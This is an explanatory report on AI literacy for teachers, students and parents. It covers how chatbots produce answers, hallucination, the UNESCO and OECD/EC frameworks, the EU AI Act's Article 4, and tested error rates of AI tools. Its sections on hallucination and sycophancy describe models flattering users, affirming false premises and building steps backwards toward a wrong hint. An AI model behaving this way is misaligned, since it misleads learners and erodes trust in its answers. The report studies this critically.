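# AI literacy for teachers, students and parents: what users of AI learning tools need to know

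## What AI literacy means for people who use AI learning tools

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes that people need to understand, judge and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the ability to decide not to use them. Many researchers began writing about it around 2020, and schools took it up after chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022. Students, teachers and parents use these systems, but few will ever build one.

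Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks a chatbot for help with a one-page homework essay on why the Roman Republic fell, and it returns an explanation and two book titles. The student has to decide whether to ask for a finished paragraph or for a few questions to think about, check whether the two books exist, and decide how much of this to tell the teacher. The teacher then puts the class's essays through a different AI tool, which suggests a mark and a comment for each. The teacher has to decide whether to accept the marks, and whether the students' work should have gone into the tool at all. The school has also sent home a form asking a parent to approve the chatbot account. The parent, who may never have opened the chatbot, has to find out which company will hold the child's conversations and for how long, and judge whether the child will learn more or less by using it.

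### The tools and the people behind them

An AI learning tool is any AI system that people use for teaching or study. The most familiar kind is the general chatbot, which answers questions on any subject and isn't designed specifically for school. Tutors are narrower. Many recent ones are chatbots with added instructions to give hints and hold back the answer, while older ones follow rules that experts wrote for one subject, such as algebra. Teachers use lesson planners to draft plans, quizzes and simpler versions of a text. Marking tools score work or comment on it, usually against a set of criteria.

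Two further kinds of tool produce judgements about students. Some schools and universities run systems that use attendance, past grades or log-ins to estimate who is likely to fail or drop out. The student may never see this estimate. Detectors of AI-written text estimate the probability that a machine wrote an essay, and a hurried reader can easily mistake that probability for proof.

Each AI learning tool involves several parties. A model developer trains the underlying AI model. A product vendor builds the tool around it, writes the standing instructions that the user does not see, and chooses what to store. The school picks the product, signs the contract and sets the rules, and the user decides what to type in. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Sometimes a government is also involved. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026,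 Associated Press) reports that Utah's education board has negotiated privacy agreements and discounts for its schools. These roles matter when something goes wrong, because a teacher can change the prompt (what the user types or uploads) but only the vendor can change the hidden instructions.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the newer tools run on a language model, an AI system that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and produces its answer piece by piece. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's completions are close to random. Training on millions of sentences repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, until plausible endings such as "right", "around" or "back" become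 likely. According to OpenAI, the finished model keeps no copies of the sentences. But the same page also describes removing duplicates to lower the risk that the model repeats training data, so the model can evidently reproduce some passages.

A second stage, called post-training, makes the text-completing model behave like an assistant. People write sample answers and compare different answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

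When the student presses Enter, the program combines the vendor's instructions, the conversation so far, the new prompt, and any web pages or files the product has fetched into the model's input. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program selects one, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

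CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, gives much the same account but warns that the full story is more complex. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes one complication. Researchers looked inside one of the company's models as it completed a rhyming couplet and found that it had selected the rhyme word before it began the second line. When they suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. A system that produces text one word at a time can therefore still plan ahead, so "it's only autocomplete" is a poor guide to what it can do.

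Because chance plays a part in how a language model responds, two students who type the same question can get different answers, and so can one student who asks twice. A teacher who runs the same essay twice through a marking tool built on a language model may get a different comment or mark the second time.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

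Part of their explanation lies in the first stage of training. A model that has processed enough text rarely makes spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. If the date appeared in the training text once or never, hundreds of wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should produce false dates for at least a fifth of birthdays, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

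The other part concerns the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who tune a model to score well on these tests push it towards guessing.

Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism compatible with this account. The Claude model they examined declined to answer by default, but an internal signal for familiar names switched that default off. A name that had appeared in the model's training, but about which it had learned nothing else, could trigger the signal by mistake, and the model then invented an answer. This suggests taking particular care with homework on subjects the model may have learned little about, such as a minor battle or a lesser-known author. Newer models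 hallucinate less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that hallucinations dropped significantly with GPT-5, a 2025 model, but still occur.

Some AI errors are easy to spot. At the teacher training in Charleston, South Carolina, that Gecker and Bynum describe, an instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world, and the audience laughed when it labeled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". The demonstration works because teachers already know where Egypt is. Students usually ask about a subject because they do not know it yet, so they may not notice an invented book title, which looks just like a real one.

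Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats the user's false claim even though it gives the correct answer when asked neutrally. If the model can't give the correct answer even then, confirming the user's mistake is an ordinary error. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated compliment, whether or not the user is right. Anthropic's researchers found a related behaviour when they gave a model a hard maths problem with a wrong hint. The model worked backwards from the hint, producing steps that led to it. A student who types "I got 4, can you show me why?" may therefore get a neat derivation of a wrong answer.

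The most likely source of sycophancy is post-training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if the people who compare answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favour those that go along with the user's premise, training on their choices makes the model more likely to agree, even when the premise is false. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model of ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become "noticeably more sycophantic", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's first explanation, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

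Human ratings do not always favor validating answers, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of ratings and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) accepts that a tutor may reasonably follow the teacher's notation or phrase a correction gently. The risk it describes is that a tutor leaves a learner with a lasting misconception, misplaced confidence or too much reliance on the tool.

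### Two definitions, and why neither is final

Most later work builds on two academic definitions of AI literacy. The earlier is in *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which reviewed 150 documents, from conference papers to university syllabuses, to find out what experts think non-technical people should know and what such people tend to get wrong. It defines AI literacy as a set of competences that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work, but does not mention school. It lists seventeen competences, each one thing a person should be able to do, grouped under five questions.

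| Question | Competences in Long and Magerko |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | Recognising AI; understanding intelligence; knowing that AI draws on several fields and technologies; telling general from narrow AI |
| What can AI do? | Identifying its strengths and weaknesses; imagining future AI |
| How does AI work? | Knowledge representations; how computers make decisions; the steps of machine learning; the human role in AI; data literacy; learning from data; interpreting data critically; how AI acts on the physical world; sensors |
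| How should AI be used? | Ethical issues, among them privacy, bias and accountability |
| How do people perceive AI? | Knowing that people program AI systems |

Nine of the seventeen competencies concern how AI works, and a parent reading a consent form doesn't need several of these, such as the one on sensors. The competence on AI's strengths and weaknesses fits the homework case best, because it includes deciding when to use AI and when to rely on human skill. Its wording has held up better than the details of what AI does well or badly. In 2020 Long and Magerko could write that humans were still better at most tasks requiring creativity or the transfer of knowledge, but anyone who relied on that now would badly misjudge the tools.

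The field's other starting point is a review of 30 studies by Ng and colleagues (2021), which produced four dimensions of AI literacy: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating with it, and ethics. The scheme is short enough to build a test on, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did so for teachers in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. Under evaluating and creating, they ask whether a teacher can tell when AI would benefit students' learning.

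Neither definition treats AI literacy as a branch of computer science. Long and Magerko argue that most people who deal with AI in daily life will not need to program it, and that a coding requirement would keep many learners out. Skill at prompting is not enough either, because the student with the Roman essay could write an excellent prompt, get an excellent page and learn nothing about Rome. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer schools training in their own tools, but Gecker and Bynum found growing agreement among educators that writing good prompts is only part of AI literacy. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told them that AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it". *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (2026) also notes that most definitions include judging whether people should use a system at all.

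Beyond that core, researchers agree on little. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies and found the term applied both to kindergarten children playing with social robots and to undergraduates practising prompts. Some studies treated literacy as working skill, some as critical judgement, and others as something that brings indirect benefits. They presented AI variously as a technical subject, a tool and a force in society. Gu and Ericson excluded studies of learning *with* AI, and also teachers' own literacy, which they treated as a separate topic. Those limits are sensible for a review, but students, teachers and parents who use AI learning tools need to know both what AI is and how relying on it affects a student's learning.

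### The kinds of evidence

Expert frameworks, such as those of UNESCO (the UN's education agency) and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), list what specialists and governments believe people should know. They are not evidence that people who master this material learn more or come to less harm.

Checks of AI learning tools can reveal faults that no single user would notice, such as a marking tool that scores one group of students lower for equal work. But each result applies only to the version of the product that was tested, and vendors change models often. A high accuracy score also does not mean that a tool will signal when an answer is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues describe two models that differ only in that one signals uncertainty and the other always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on a test that counts only correct answers.

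Most of the evidence on how companies handle users' data comes from documents, such as contracts and privacy policies, which set out what a company has promised, and laws, which set out what it must do. Known breaches and court cases show what happened in particular instances, but give little indication of how common such instances are.

Experiments can test whether a tool helps students learn. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which students get the tool, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. A quasi-experiment compares groups that already existed, such as two classes, so one group may do better because it had a better teacher. With either design, the meaning of the result depends heavily on whether students took the final test with the tool or without it. Good work done with the tool may reflect cognitive offloading, which means letting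 a tool do thinking that students would otherwise do themselves. Trials of AI literacy lessons have a similar problem, because students who score higher on a quiz right after the course may not do their homework any differently months later.

Researchers measure what users know mainly through self-report and objective tests. In self-report, people rate themselves. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ask teachers how far they agree that they are skilled in using AI for daily tasks. These ratings measure confidence, which may be misplaced. Objective tests have right and wrong answers. In one question from Zhang and colleagues' test, teachers choose which of four classroom tasks suits a chatbot's "high temperature" setting, which makes its output more varied. Such tests measure only the knowledge their questions cover. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) notes that both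 kinds of instrument tend to cover only one side of the subject, so those that measure the ability to use AI rarely cover its social effects. Researchers can also watch people use a tool, which comes closer to measuring real behaviour but usually involves far fewer participants.

Surveys reach the most people and are the best source on how many students use AI or how many teachers have had training. But they depend on people remembering accurately and answering honestly, and students may not answer honestly about using AI for homework because the question is close to asking whether they cheated. A survey can show that students who use AI more get lower grades, but it cannot show whether AI lowered their grades or struggling students turned to AI.

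## What the international frameworks ask users to know

Competence frameworks usually list knowledge and skills by topic and level, and ministries and schools adapt them into lessons, teacher training and sometimes tests. Three frameworks for AI literacy have wide international backing. UNESCO launched two in 2024, one for students and one for teachers, and the OECD and the European Commission followed in June 2026 with one for primary and secondary students. All three are advisory, so they help students only if someone turns them into teaching. The European Union has also put AI literacy into law, but that law concerns the staff of organisations, including schools, and not students.

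### UNESCO's twelve competences for students

Miao and Shiohira's *AI Competency Framework for Students* arranges UNESCO's student competences in a grid, with four broad aspects of AI as rows, three levels as columns, and one competence in each cell.

| Aspect | Understand | Apply | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Human agency | Human accountability | Citizenship in the era of AI |
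| Ethics of AI | Embodied ethics | Safe and responsible use | Ethics by design |
| AI techniques and applications | AI foundations | Application skills | Creating AI tools |
| AI system design | Problem scoping | Architecture design | Iteration and feedback loops |

UNESCO intends the Understand level as the foundation for every student, and the other two build on it.

The first row starts with the idea that people direct AI and that developers' decisions affect the rights and lives of everyone who uses it. At the Apply level, students learn that people remain responsible for what a system does and should not leave high-stakes decisions to it. At the Create level, they learn how AI affects society and what citizens can do about those effects.

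"Embodied ethics" means that students should absorb a few principles well enough to act on them. The principles are to do no harm, keep the use of AI in proportion, avoid discrimination, leave decisions with humans and insist on transparency. Proportion is probably the most useful for homework, because it means weighing the benefits of AI against its risks and drawbacks before using it. The next level, "safe and responsible use", includes control over one's own data. Under "ethics by design", students should build ethical considerations into a system from the start.

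The third row starts with basic knowledge of data and algorithms, moves on to some programming and the use of open AI tools, and ends with adapting existing toolkits into new tools. In the last row, students decide whether a problem suits AI, then plan the AI system's data, model and interface, and finally test and improve it.

Miao and Shiohira want to prepare students as "responsible users and co-creators of AI". Four of the twelve competences in their grid, Creating AI tools and the three in the system design row, concern building AI. A student who only wants help with an essay won't need to design a system's architecture. But problem scoping is useful even to that student, because it includes asking whether, on legal, ethical and logical grounds, AI should be used in a given situation. None of the twelve is mainly about checking an answer, although a chatbot user needs to do that every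 day.

### UNESCO's fifteen competences for teachers

According to UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*, the student and teacher frameworks are meant to guide countries in helping both groups understand AI's potential and risks. By UNESCO's count, only seven countries had a framework or training programme on AI for teachers in 2022.

The teacher framework, by Fengchun Miao and Mutlu Cukurova, uses the same kind of grid, with five aspects and three levels called Acquire, Deepen and Create.

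| Aspect | Acquire | Deepen | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Human agency | Human accountability | Social responsibility |
| Ethics of AI | Ethical principles | Safe and responsible use | Co-creating ethical rules |
| AI foundations and applications | Basic AI techniques and applications | Application skills | Creating with AI |
| AI pedagogy | AI-assisted teaching | AI-pedagogy integration | AI-enhanced pedagogical transformation |
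| AI for professional learning | AI enabling lifelong professional learning | AI to enhance organisational learning | AI to support professional transformation |

Acquire is the level for all teachers and covers what they need to know to choose a suitable tool and use it for lesson preparation, teaching and assessment while limiting the risks. Deepen is for teachers with some experience who want to include AI in how they design their teaching. Create is for those who adapt tools, help write rules for their school or rethink how they teach.

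The first three rows resemble the student grid. The other two are new because teachers use AI on other people's behalf. The AI pedagogy row covers whether and how a tool helps a class learn, which even a teacher who uses the tool skilfully can get wrong. The professional learning row covers teachers' own development and matters less for the decisions in this report.

When an AI tool suggests marks for essays, human accountability applies because the teacher remains responsible for the marks. Safe and responsible use also applies, which includes respecting data privacy and intellectual property when choosing and using tools. UNESCO places both at the Deepen level but introduces using AI for assessment earlier, at the Acquire level. A training course that followed the levels strictly in order could have teachers putting students' essays into a marking tool before it had properly covered privacy.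 A school would do better to teach AI assessment and privacy together.

### The OECD and European Commission framework

The third framework is *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, or the AILit Framework for short. The OECD and European Commission released a draft for comment in 2025, and the OECD and European Union published the final version on 18 June 2026. The framework contributes to the AI literacy part of PISA 2029, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds.

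The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* defines AI literacy as the technical knowledge, durable skills and "future-ready attitudes" people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. The framework divides AI literacy into nineteen competences across four domains.

Engage with AI is the foundational domain and has seven competences. Students recognise where AI is at work, describe AI without misleading language, evaluate its outputs and examine how recommendations can narrow what they see. They also compare the energy and resources that AI systems consume, explain how AI can amplify bias, and judge whether a particular use of AI fits ethical principles.

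The other domains have four competences each. In Create with AI, students use AI to explore ideas, combine several tools in one project, get feedback on their work, and consider originality and copyright. In Manage AI, they decide whether a task calls for AI, choose a suitable kind, divide work between people and machines, and monitor the result. In Shape AI, they investigate what a system is for and where it fails, evaluate it against criteria, design with attention to data, and suggest improvements that benefit people.

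The interactive edition of the AILit Framework links every competence to knowledge statements, skills and attitudes. For example, directing AI to give feedback draws on the knowledge that the same input may produce different outputs, the skills of creativity and computational thinking, and the attitudes of being innovative and adaptable. The knowledge statements are specific enough to teach or test. The attitudes are much vaguer, and a teacher would struggle to judge whether a student had become adaptable.

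The four domains are based on what people do with AI, which suits users better than UNESCO's arrangement by subject area. The student with the Roman essay is engaging with an answer, perhaps creating something from it, and deciding which parts of the work to keep. Even Shape AI needs less technical skill than its name suggests. In one classroom activity, students list the data they would collect to train a recycling sorter. In another, they suggest how a tool that predicts demand for library books could be fairer or more useful. Rowe (2026) notes in the launch announcement, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, that some activities need no access to AI.

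### One competence from basic to advanced

The competence closest to everyday chatbot use is the third in Engage with AI: "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected." The OECD and the Commission describe it at three levels, each with a classroom activity.

At the basic level, students understand why they should verify an AI output and recognise how they could do so. In one activity, a class compares an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the reliable method their teacher has already taught them.

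Intermediate students check AI output themselves against trusted sources and the requirements of the task. In one activity, they plan a day out for a tourist in their home town. The teacher hands out AI recommendations for local restaurants, and small groups look for any that are out of date, wrong or invented. They then use their own knowledge of the town to decide whether a visitor would like the restaurants that do exist, since a real restaurant can still be a poor suggestion.

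At the advanced level, students must justify a decision to accept, revise or reject what the AI produced. For example, the teacher presents several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event, and students consult primary or secondary sources and argue which one belongs in a final report. There may be no single correct answer, so looking up a fact isn't enough.

In the essay on the Roman Republic, a basic student would know that the two book titles need checking. An intermediate student would search a library catalogue and find that one of them doesn't exist. An advanced student might find both books, discover that the chatbot's explanation relied heavily on one historian's view, and rewrite the paragraph to include another historian's.

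The progression is sensible, but the classroom activities are easier than homework in one respect, because students in all three are told to check the AI output. In the restaurant and history activities, the teacher also supplies that output. At home, nobody tells students to check an answer, and they may know too little about Rome to doubt it. Since nobody will verify every sentence, students also have to decide which claims to check, and the competence leaves that decision almost entirely to them.

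### What the consultation changed

The OECD and the Commission revised the draft after a long consultation. *From Draft to Dialogue* (Finnegan, 2025) reports that more than 1,200 people took part in over 50 in-person or online meetings, and that more than 800 people from 97 countries completed a survey. Of these respondents, 84% thought the framework addressed a real need, and 81% said they were likely or very likely to adopt it.

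Participants wanted more on reflection, including how to recognise manipulation, regulate emotions and set boundaries when using AI. They wanted students and teachers to have a say in AI as well as use it. They also asked for practical classroom help, a more cautious attitude towards AI, and more attention to its environmental impact.

The clearest changes are practical. According to Rowe, each competence now has expectations at three levels and accompanying activities, because teachers wanted something they could use in existing subjects rather than an extra subject. The MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, described the draft as having 22 competences and a fourth domain called "designing AI". The final version has 19 competences, and the fourth domain is now called "Shape AI". The new name fits the request to treat students as people who can influence AI even if they never build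 it.

One advanced activity shows the more cautious attitude. Students examine screenshots of chatbots and apps for features that may persuade more than inform, such as "streak" counts, named characters and overly agreeable responses. This is the framework's most direct treatment of sycophancy, though it doesn't use the word. It presents agreeableness as something a company might design to keep people using a product. That is possible, but students should also know that sycophancy can arise unintentionally.

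Rowe also says that the final framework helps students think about AI's influence on their relationships and set healthy boundaries. But none of the nineteen competence statements mentions boundaries or emotional reliance on AI. A longer discussion of AI companions, chatbots that people use for personal conversation, is in the introduction, so a curriculum writer who copied only the list of competences would miss it.

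### How the three frameworks differ

All three frameworks require people to stay responsible for decisions and include ethics in AI literacy. They differ more on the practical questions that come up when someone uses a learning tool.

| | UNESCO, students | UNESCO, teachers | OECD and Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | School students, through those who write curricula | Teachers, through those who plan their training | Primary and secondary students, through teachers, school leaders, policymakers and learning designers |
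| Model limits | Within AI foundations and ethics; no competence mainly about checking answers | Within choosing and using tools | A separate competence on accepting, revising or rejecting outputs |
| Personal data | Informed consent, under safe and responsible use | Respect for privacy, under safe and responsible use | No competence statement; scattered through the supporting text |
| Choosing not to use AI | Within problem scoping and the principle of proportion | Within judging whether a tool suits its purpose | A separate competence on deciding whether to use AI for a task |
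| Building AI | Four of twelve competences | Adapting or making tools, at the highest level | Four competences on investigating, evaluating, designing and improving AI |

The 2026 framework is the most useful of the three on the choice not to use AI. In the intermediate activity, the teacher names everyday tasks, and students go to the corner of the classroom that stands for their answer and argue for it: leave the task to AI, do it with AI's help, do it without AI, or undecided. Advanced students break essay writing into steps, from choosing a topic to proofreading, and work out which steps AI could help with and which need their own voice and reasoning. They also consult the school's rules. Rowe adds that refusing or limiting AI can be a responsible and informed choice.

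This competence still omits what the student is supposed to learn from the task. The criteria for students to consider are how complex the task is, how much human judgement it needs and whether using AI would be ethical. A teacher may set a chapter so that students practise summarising, but if an AI tool can summarise it accurately, a student could reasonably conclude from these criteria that AI suits the task. Pati Ruiz of Digital Promise, a US education non-profit, comes closer to addressing this in a comment printed at the start of the domain, saying that managing AI well requires clear learning goals. For learning tools, the competence itself should include that requirement.

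### Personal data

UNESCO is stricter on personal data. Under safe and responsible use, it expects students to ensure that their data are collected, shared, archived and deleted only with their informed consent. To do this, a student would need to know what a tool collects, who receives it, how long they keep it and how to have it deleted. The fourteen-year-old would have to ask these questions before typing anything, and the parent with the consent form would have to ask them too.

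This is clear about what should happen, but it is harder to defend as a competence because it makes students responsible for things that companies and schools mostly decide. Nobody can give informed consent to a policy they can't understand, and a student can't easily refuse a tool that a teacher requires. UNESCO also puts the competence at the Apply level, so a student who stops at the Understand level never reaches it.

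The 2026 framework has the opposite problem, because none of its nineteen competence statements mentions personal data. The subject appears only in the supporting text. At the basic level of the competence on recommendations, students know that AI can use data about them to make recommendations or predictions. One knowledge statement explains that training data may include private information that developers obtained without consent. Another explains that AI systems can gather data during a conversation, and a third lists respect for privacy as a feature of responsible design. In one activity, students discuss a tool that uses browsing history to advertise discounts, and weigh the savings against the loss of privacy.

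Of these, the statement about data gathered in conversation matters most for chatbot users. The interactive edition attaches it to only one competence, getting feedback from generative AI. It fits well there because students seeking feedback often paste in their own writing. But the accompanying activities deal with better prompts, geometry and revising a draft. None of the nineteen competences has students practise deciding what to leave out of a prompt, such as a classmate's name or a medical detail in a personal essay.

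The subject is even easier to miss in the printed edition. The interactive version links the competence on intellectual property to the statement about private data in training sets, but the printed edition gives it the same knowledge, skills and attitudes as the competence on making prototypes, apparently because of a layout mistake.

Rowe describes privacy as one of the ethical questions that run through the whole framework. This avoids confining it to a single, easily forgotten lesson, but risks leaving the topic without any lesson. Teachers who use the 2026 framework should add an explicit exercise on what not to type into a chatbot, and UNESCO's wording supports this.

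### What parents get

None of the three frameworks has a separate list of competences for parents. The European Commission names teachers, education leaders, policymakers and learning designers as the users of the 2026 framework. Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools* adds families to the groups the framework should support, and the abstract of the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* mentions learning both inside and outside the classroom.

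The support for parents and teachers amounts to a few suggestions in the introduction. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), advises them to look for warning signs of unhealthy AI use. It says they can also correct learners' beliefs that AI knows everything, gives suitable advice in every situation and is capable of a real relationship. The advice is reasonable, but parents can follow it only if they already recognise the signs and don't hold the same beliefs themselves.

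Because the framework is written for students, it also leaves out the decisions parents make for their children, such as whether to approve the account in the homework example and how much help from a chatbot is too much. Parents of younger children may also set up the account and choose its settings.

The closest substitute may be DigComp 3.0 (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025), the EU's digital competence framework for citizens, which the OECD and the EU name as a companion to their own. It covers parents as adults who use technology, but wasn't written for people deciding on a child's behalf. A useful list for parents could be short and would include reading a consent form, telling a consumer account from an education account, asking a school why it chose a tool, and noticing when a child has stopped doing the work.

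### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, deals with AI literacy. The wording adopted in 2024, which took effect on 2 February 2025, covers providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them under their own authority for professional purposes. Both must take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff and others who use AI on their behalf have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The measures should take account of what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

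A school that gives its teachers an AI lesson planner or marking tool is a deployer, unless the legal responsibility lies with the authority that runs the school. Under the 2024 wording, the school therefore has a duty as an employer to help teachers understand the tool. The Commission's guidance requires no particular course, test or certificate, but suggests that organisations keep a record of the training they provide.

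How much AI literacy is sufficient depends on the tool. A short session on errors and privacy might be enough for teachers who use a chatbot to draft worksheets. Teachers who use an AI system to grade students need to know much more, including when to override its grades. The EU AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes or decide admissions as high-risk. Its separate rules for these systems require deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

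Article 4 does little for students and parents directly. The duty covers staff and others acting for the organisation, and a student doing homework is not acting for the school. The Act's definition of AI literacy does include people affected by AI, which would cover a student whose essay AI has marked.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken Article 4. Organisations would no longer have a general duty to build AI literacy, but the Commission and member states would encourage them to do so. The Commission argued that one rule didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the duty. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can amend such a proposal before adopting it, so schools should check the current consolidated text of Article 4 rather than rely on the 2024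 wording or the proposal.

A school cannot meet its legal obligations just by giving teachers a framework. The OECD and the EU explicitly state that their AI literacy framework is not guidance on enforcing the EU AI Act. UNESCO's teacher framework fits the purpose better because it describes what teachers do, but a school would still need training on the specific tools it has bought.

### How much weight expert agreement can bear

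There were good reasons to base these frameworks on expert judgment and consultation. One obstacle to AI literacy in schools, according to the OECD and the EU, is the lack of a shared understanding of what it is and how to teach it. Schools needed guidance before long-term studies could be done, and researchers can't test whether students have become AI literate until they agree on roughly what that means. Ruiz told Finnegan that the group was looking for a "delicate balance" between a framework that could survive rapid change and one flexible enough for different countries and cultures.

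Consultation is a good way to find out whether a framework is clear, leaves out anything important and could be used by teachers. It can't show that students who learn the nineteen competences will check more answers or become less dependent on chatbots. In Finnegan's survey, 84% agreed that the framework met a real need, but a framework can address a real need ineffectively. The respondents had also chosen to comment on a document about AI literacy, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most teachers.

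Rowe mentions consulting teachers, education leaders, policymakers, learning designers, NGOs and researchers, but not students or parents. Some students and parents may have taken part through events that schools ran themselves. Still, students who use these tools at home may know things their teachers don't, such as when they feel tempted to skip the checking.

The three frameworks agree on much, but their overlap is not further support because they are not independent. The OECD and the EU based their definition partly on the AI Act and on both UNESCO frameworks, and their knowledge statements also cite Long and Magerko. The agreement shows that specialists share a view of the subject, and if that view leaves something out, the later documents may well leave it out too.

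Some competences depend on claims that researchers could test. One requires students to explain AI without giving it human traits, on the grounds that wording shapes understanding. This is plausible, but a student could learn never to say that a chatbot "thinks" and still accept everything it produces. To test the lesson, researchers would have to observe what students do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

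Other parts of the framework depend on facts about the tools, and those facts can go out of date. One knowledge statement is that AI lacks critical thinking and originality, and the works cited for it date from 2016 to 2023.

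## How accurate, fair and safe the tools are when checked

Students who follow the frameworks will check an AI learning tool's output, but nobody can check all of it, so it helps to know which errors are common. Researchers tested many of these tools in 2025 and 2026 and found error rates from a few per cent to well over half, depending on the model, the task and what the user typed. Developers keep replacing the models, so these rates are more useful for knowing where errors occur than for predicting how often a tool's current version will make them.

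### Wrong facts and invented sources

A model makes fewer false statements if it admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, from 2025, answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. They got almost the same share right, 24% and 22% respectively. SimpleQA is evidently hard for both models, so they should make fewer errors on ordinary homework questions.

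AI tools also make mistakes about news, which matters to students writing about current events. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 20% contained major factual errors. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025). The tools had been improving, though. The EBU and BBC found that, in the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen to 37%, from 51% in the BBC's earlier study.

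The student with the Roman essay also has two book titles to check. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references without giving them web search, then looked for each one in three scholarly databases. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%. These rates are probably a little too high, because 8 of 75 references counted as invented turned out to be real on a second check. The topics were scientific, so the rates for Roman history could differ.

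A newer model doesn't always invent fewer references. Haiku 4.5 invented more than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, which invented 48.8% of its references. All ten models also did worse when Naser asked for recent works instead of classic ones. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same pattern, with models inventing about 28% of the citations they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025. This is probably because their training data contains little or nothing about works published near or after the end of their training.

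Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems that could search the web. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The highest rate came from the "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report. It gave an average of 113 links per question, and a student could easily take such a long list as a sign of care.

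When Rao and colleagues gave three models a program for testing links as they wrote, the share of dead links fell to under 1%. A working link shows only that the page exists, so the student still has to open it and find the passage that supports the claim.

### Mistakes in tutoring

A tutor has to recognise that a student has made a mistake, find it and suggest what to do next. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on existing tutoring conversations and used a program to grade their replies. The models scored 91.5% to 100% on recognising a mistake, 72.5% to 78% on locating it and 46.5% to 63.5% on giving a clear next step.

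Gemini 2.5 Flash had the perfect score on recognising mistakes, but a voice version of it did far worse with real children. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) observed 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 in December 2025. The children worked in Scratch, a programming language made of visual blocks, and talked to the AI tutor while it received images of their screens. The tutor missed a mistake in 61.5% of the 603 replies that concerned errors.

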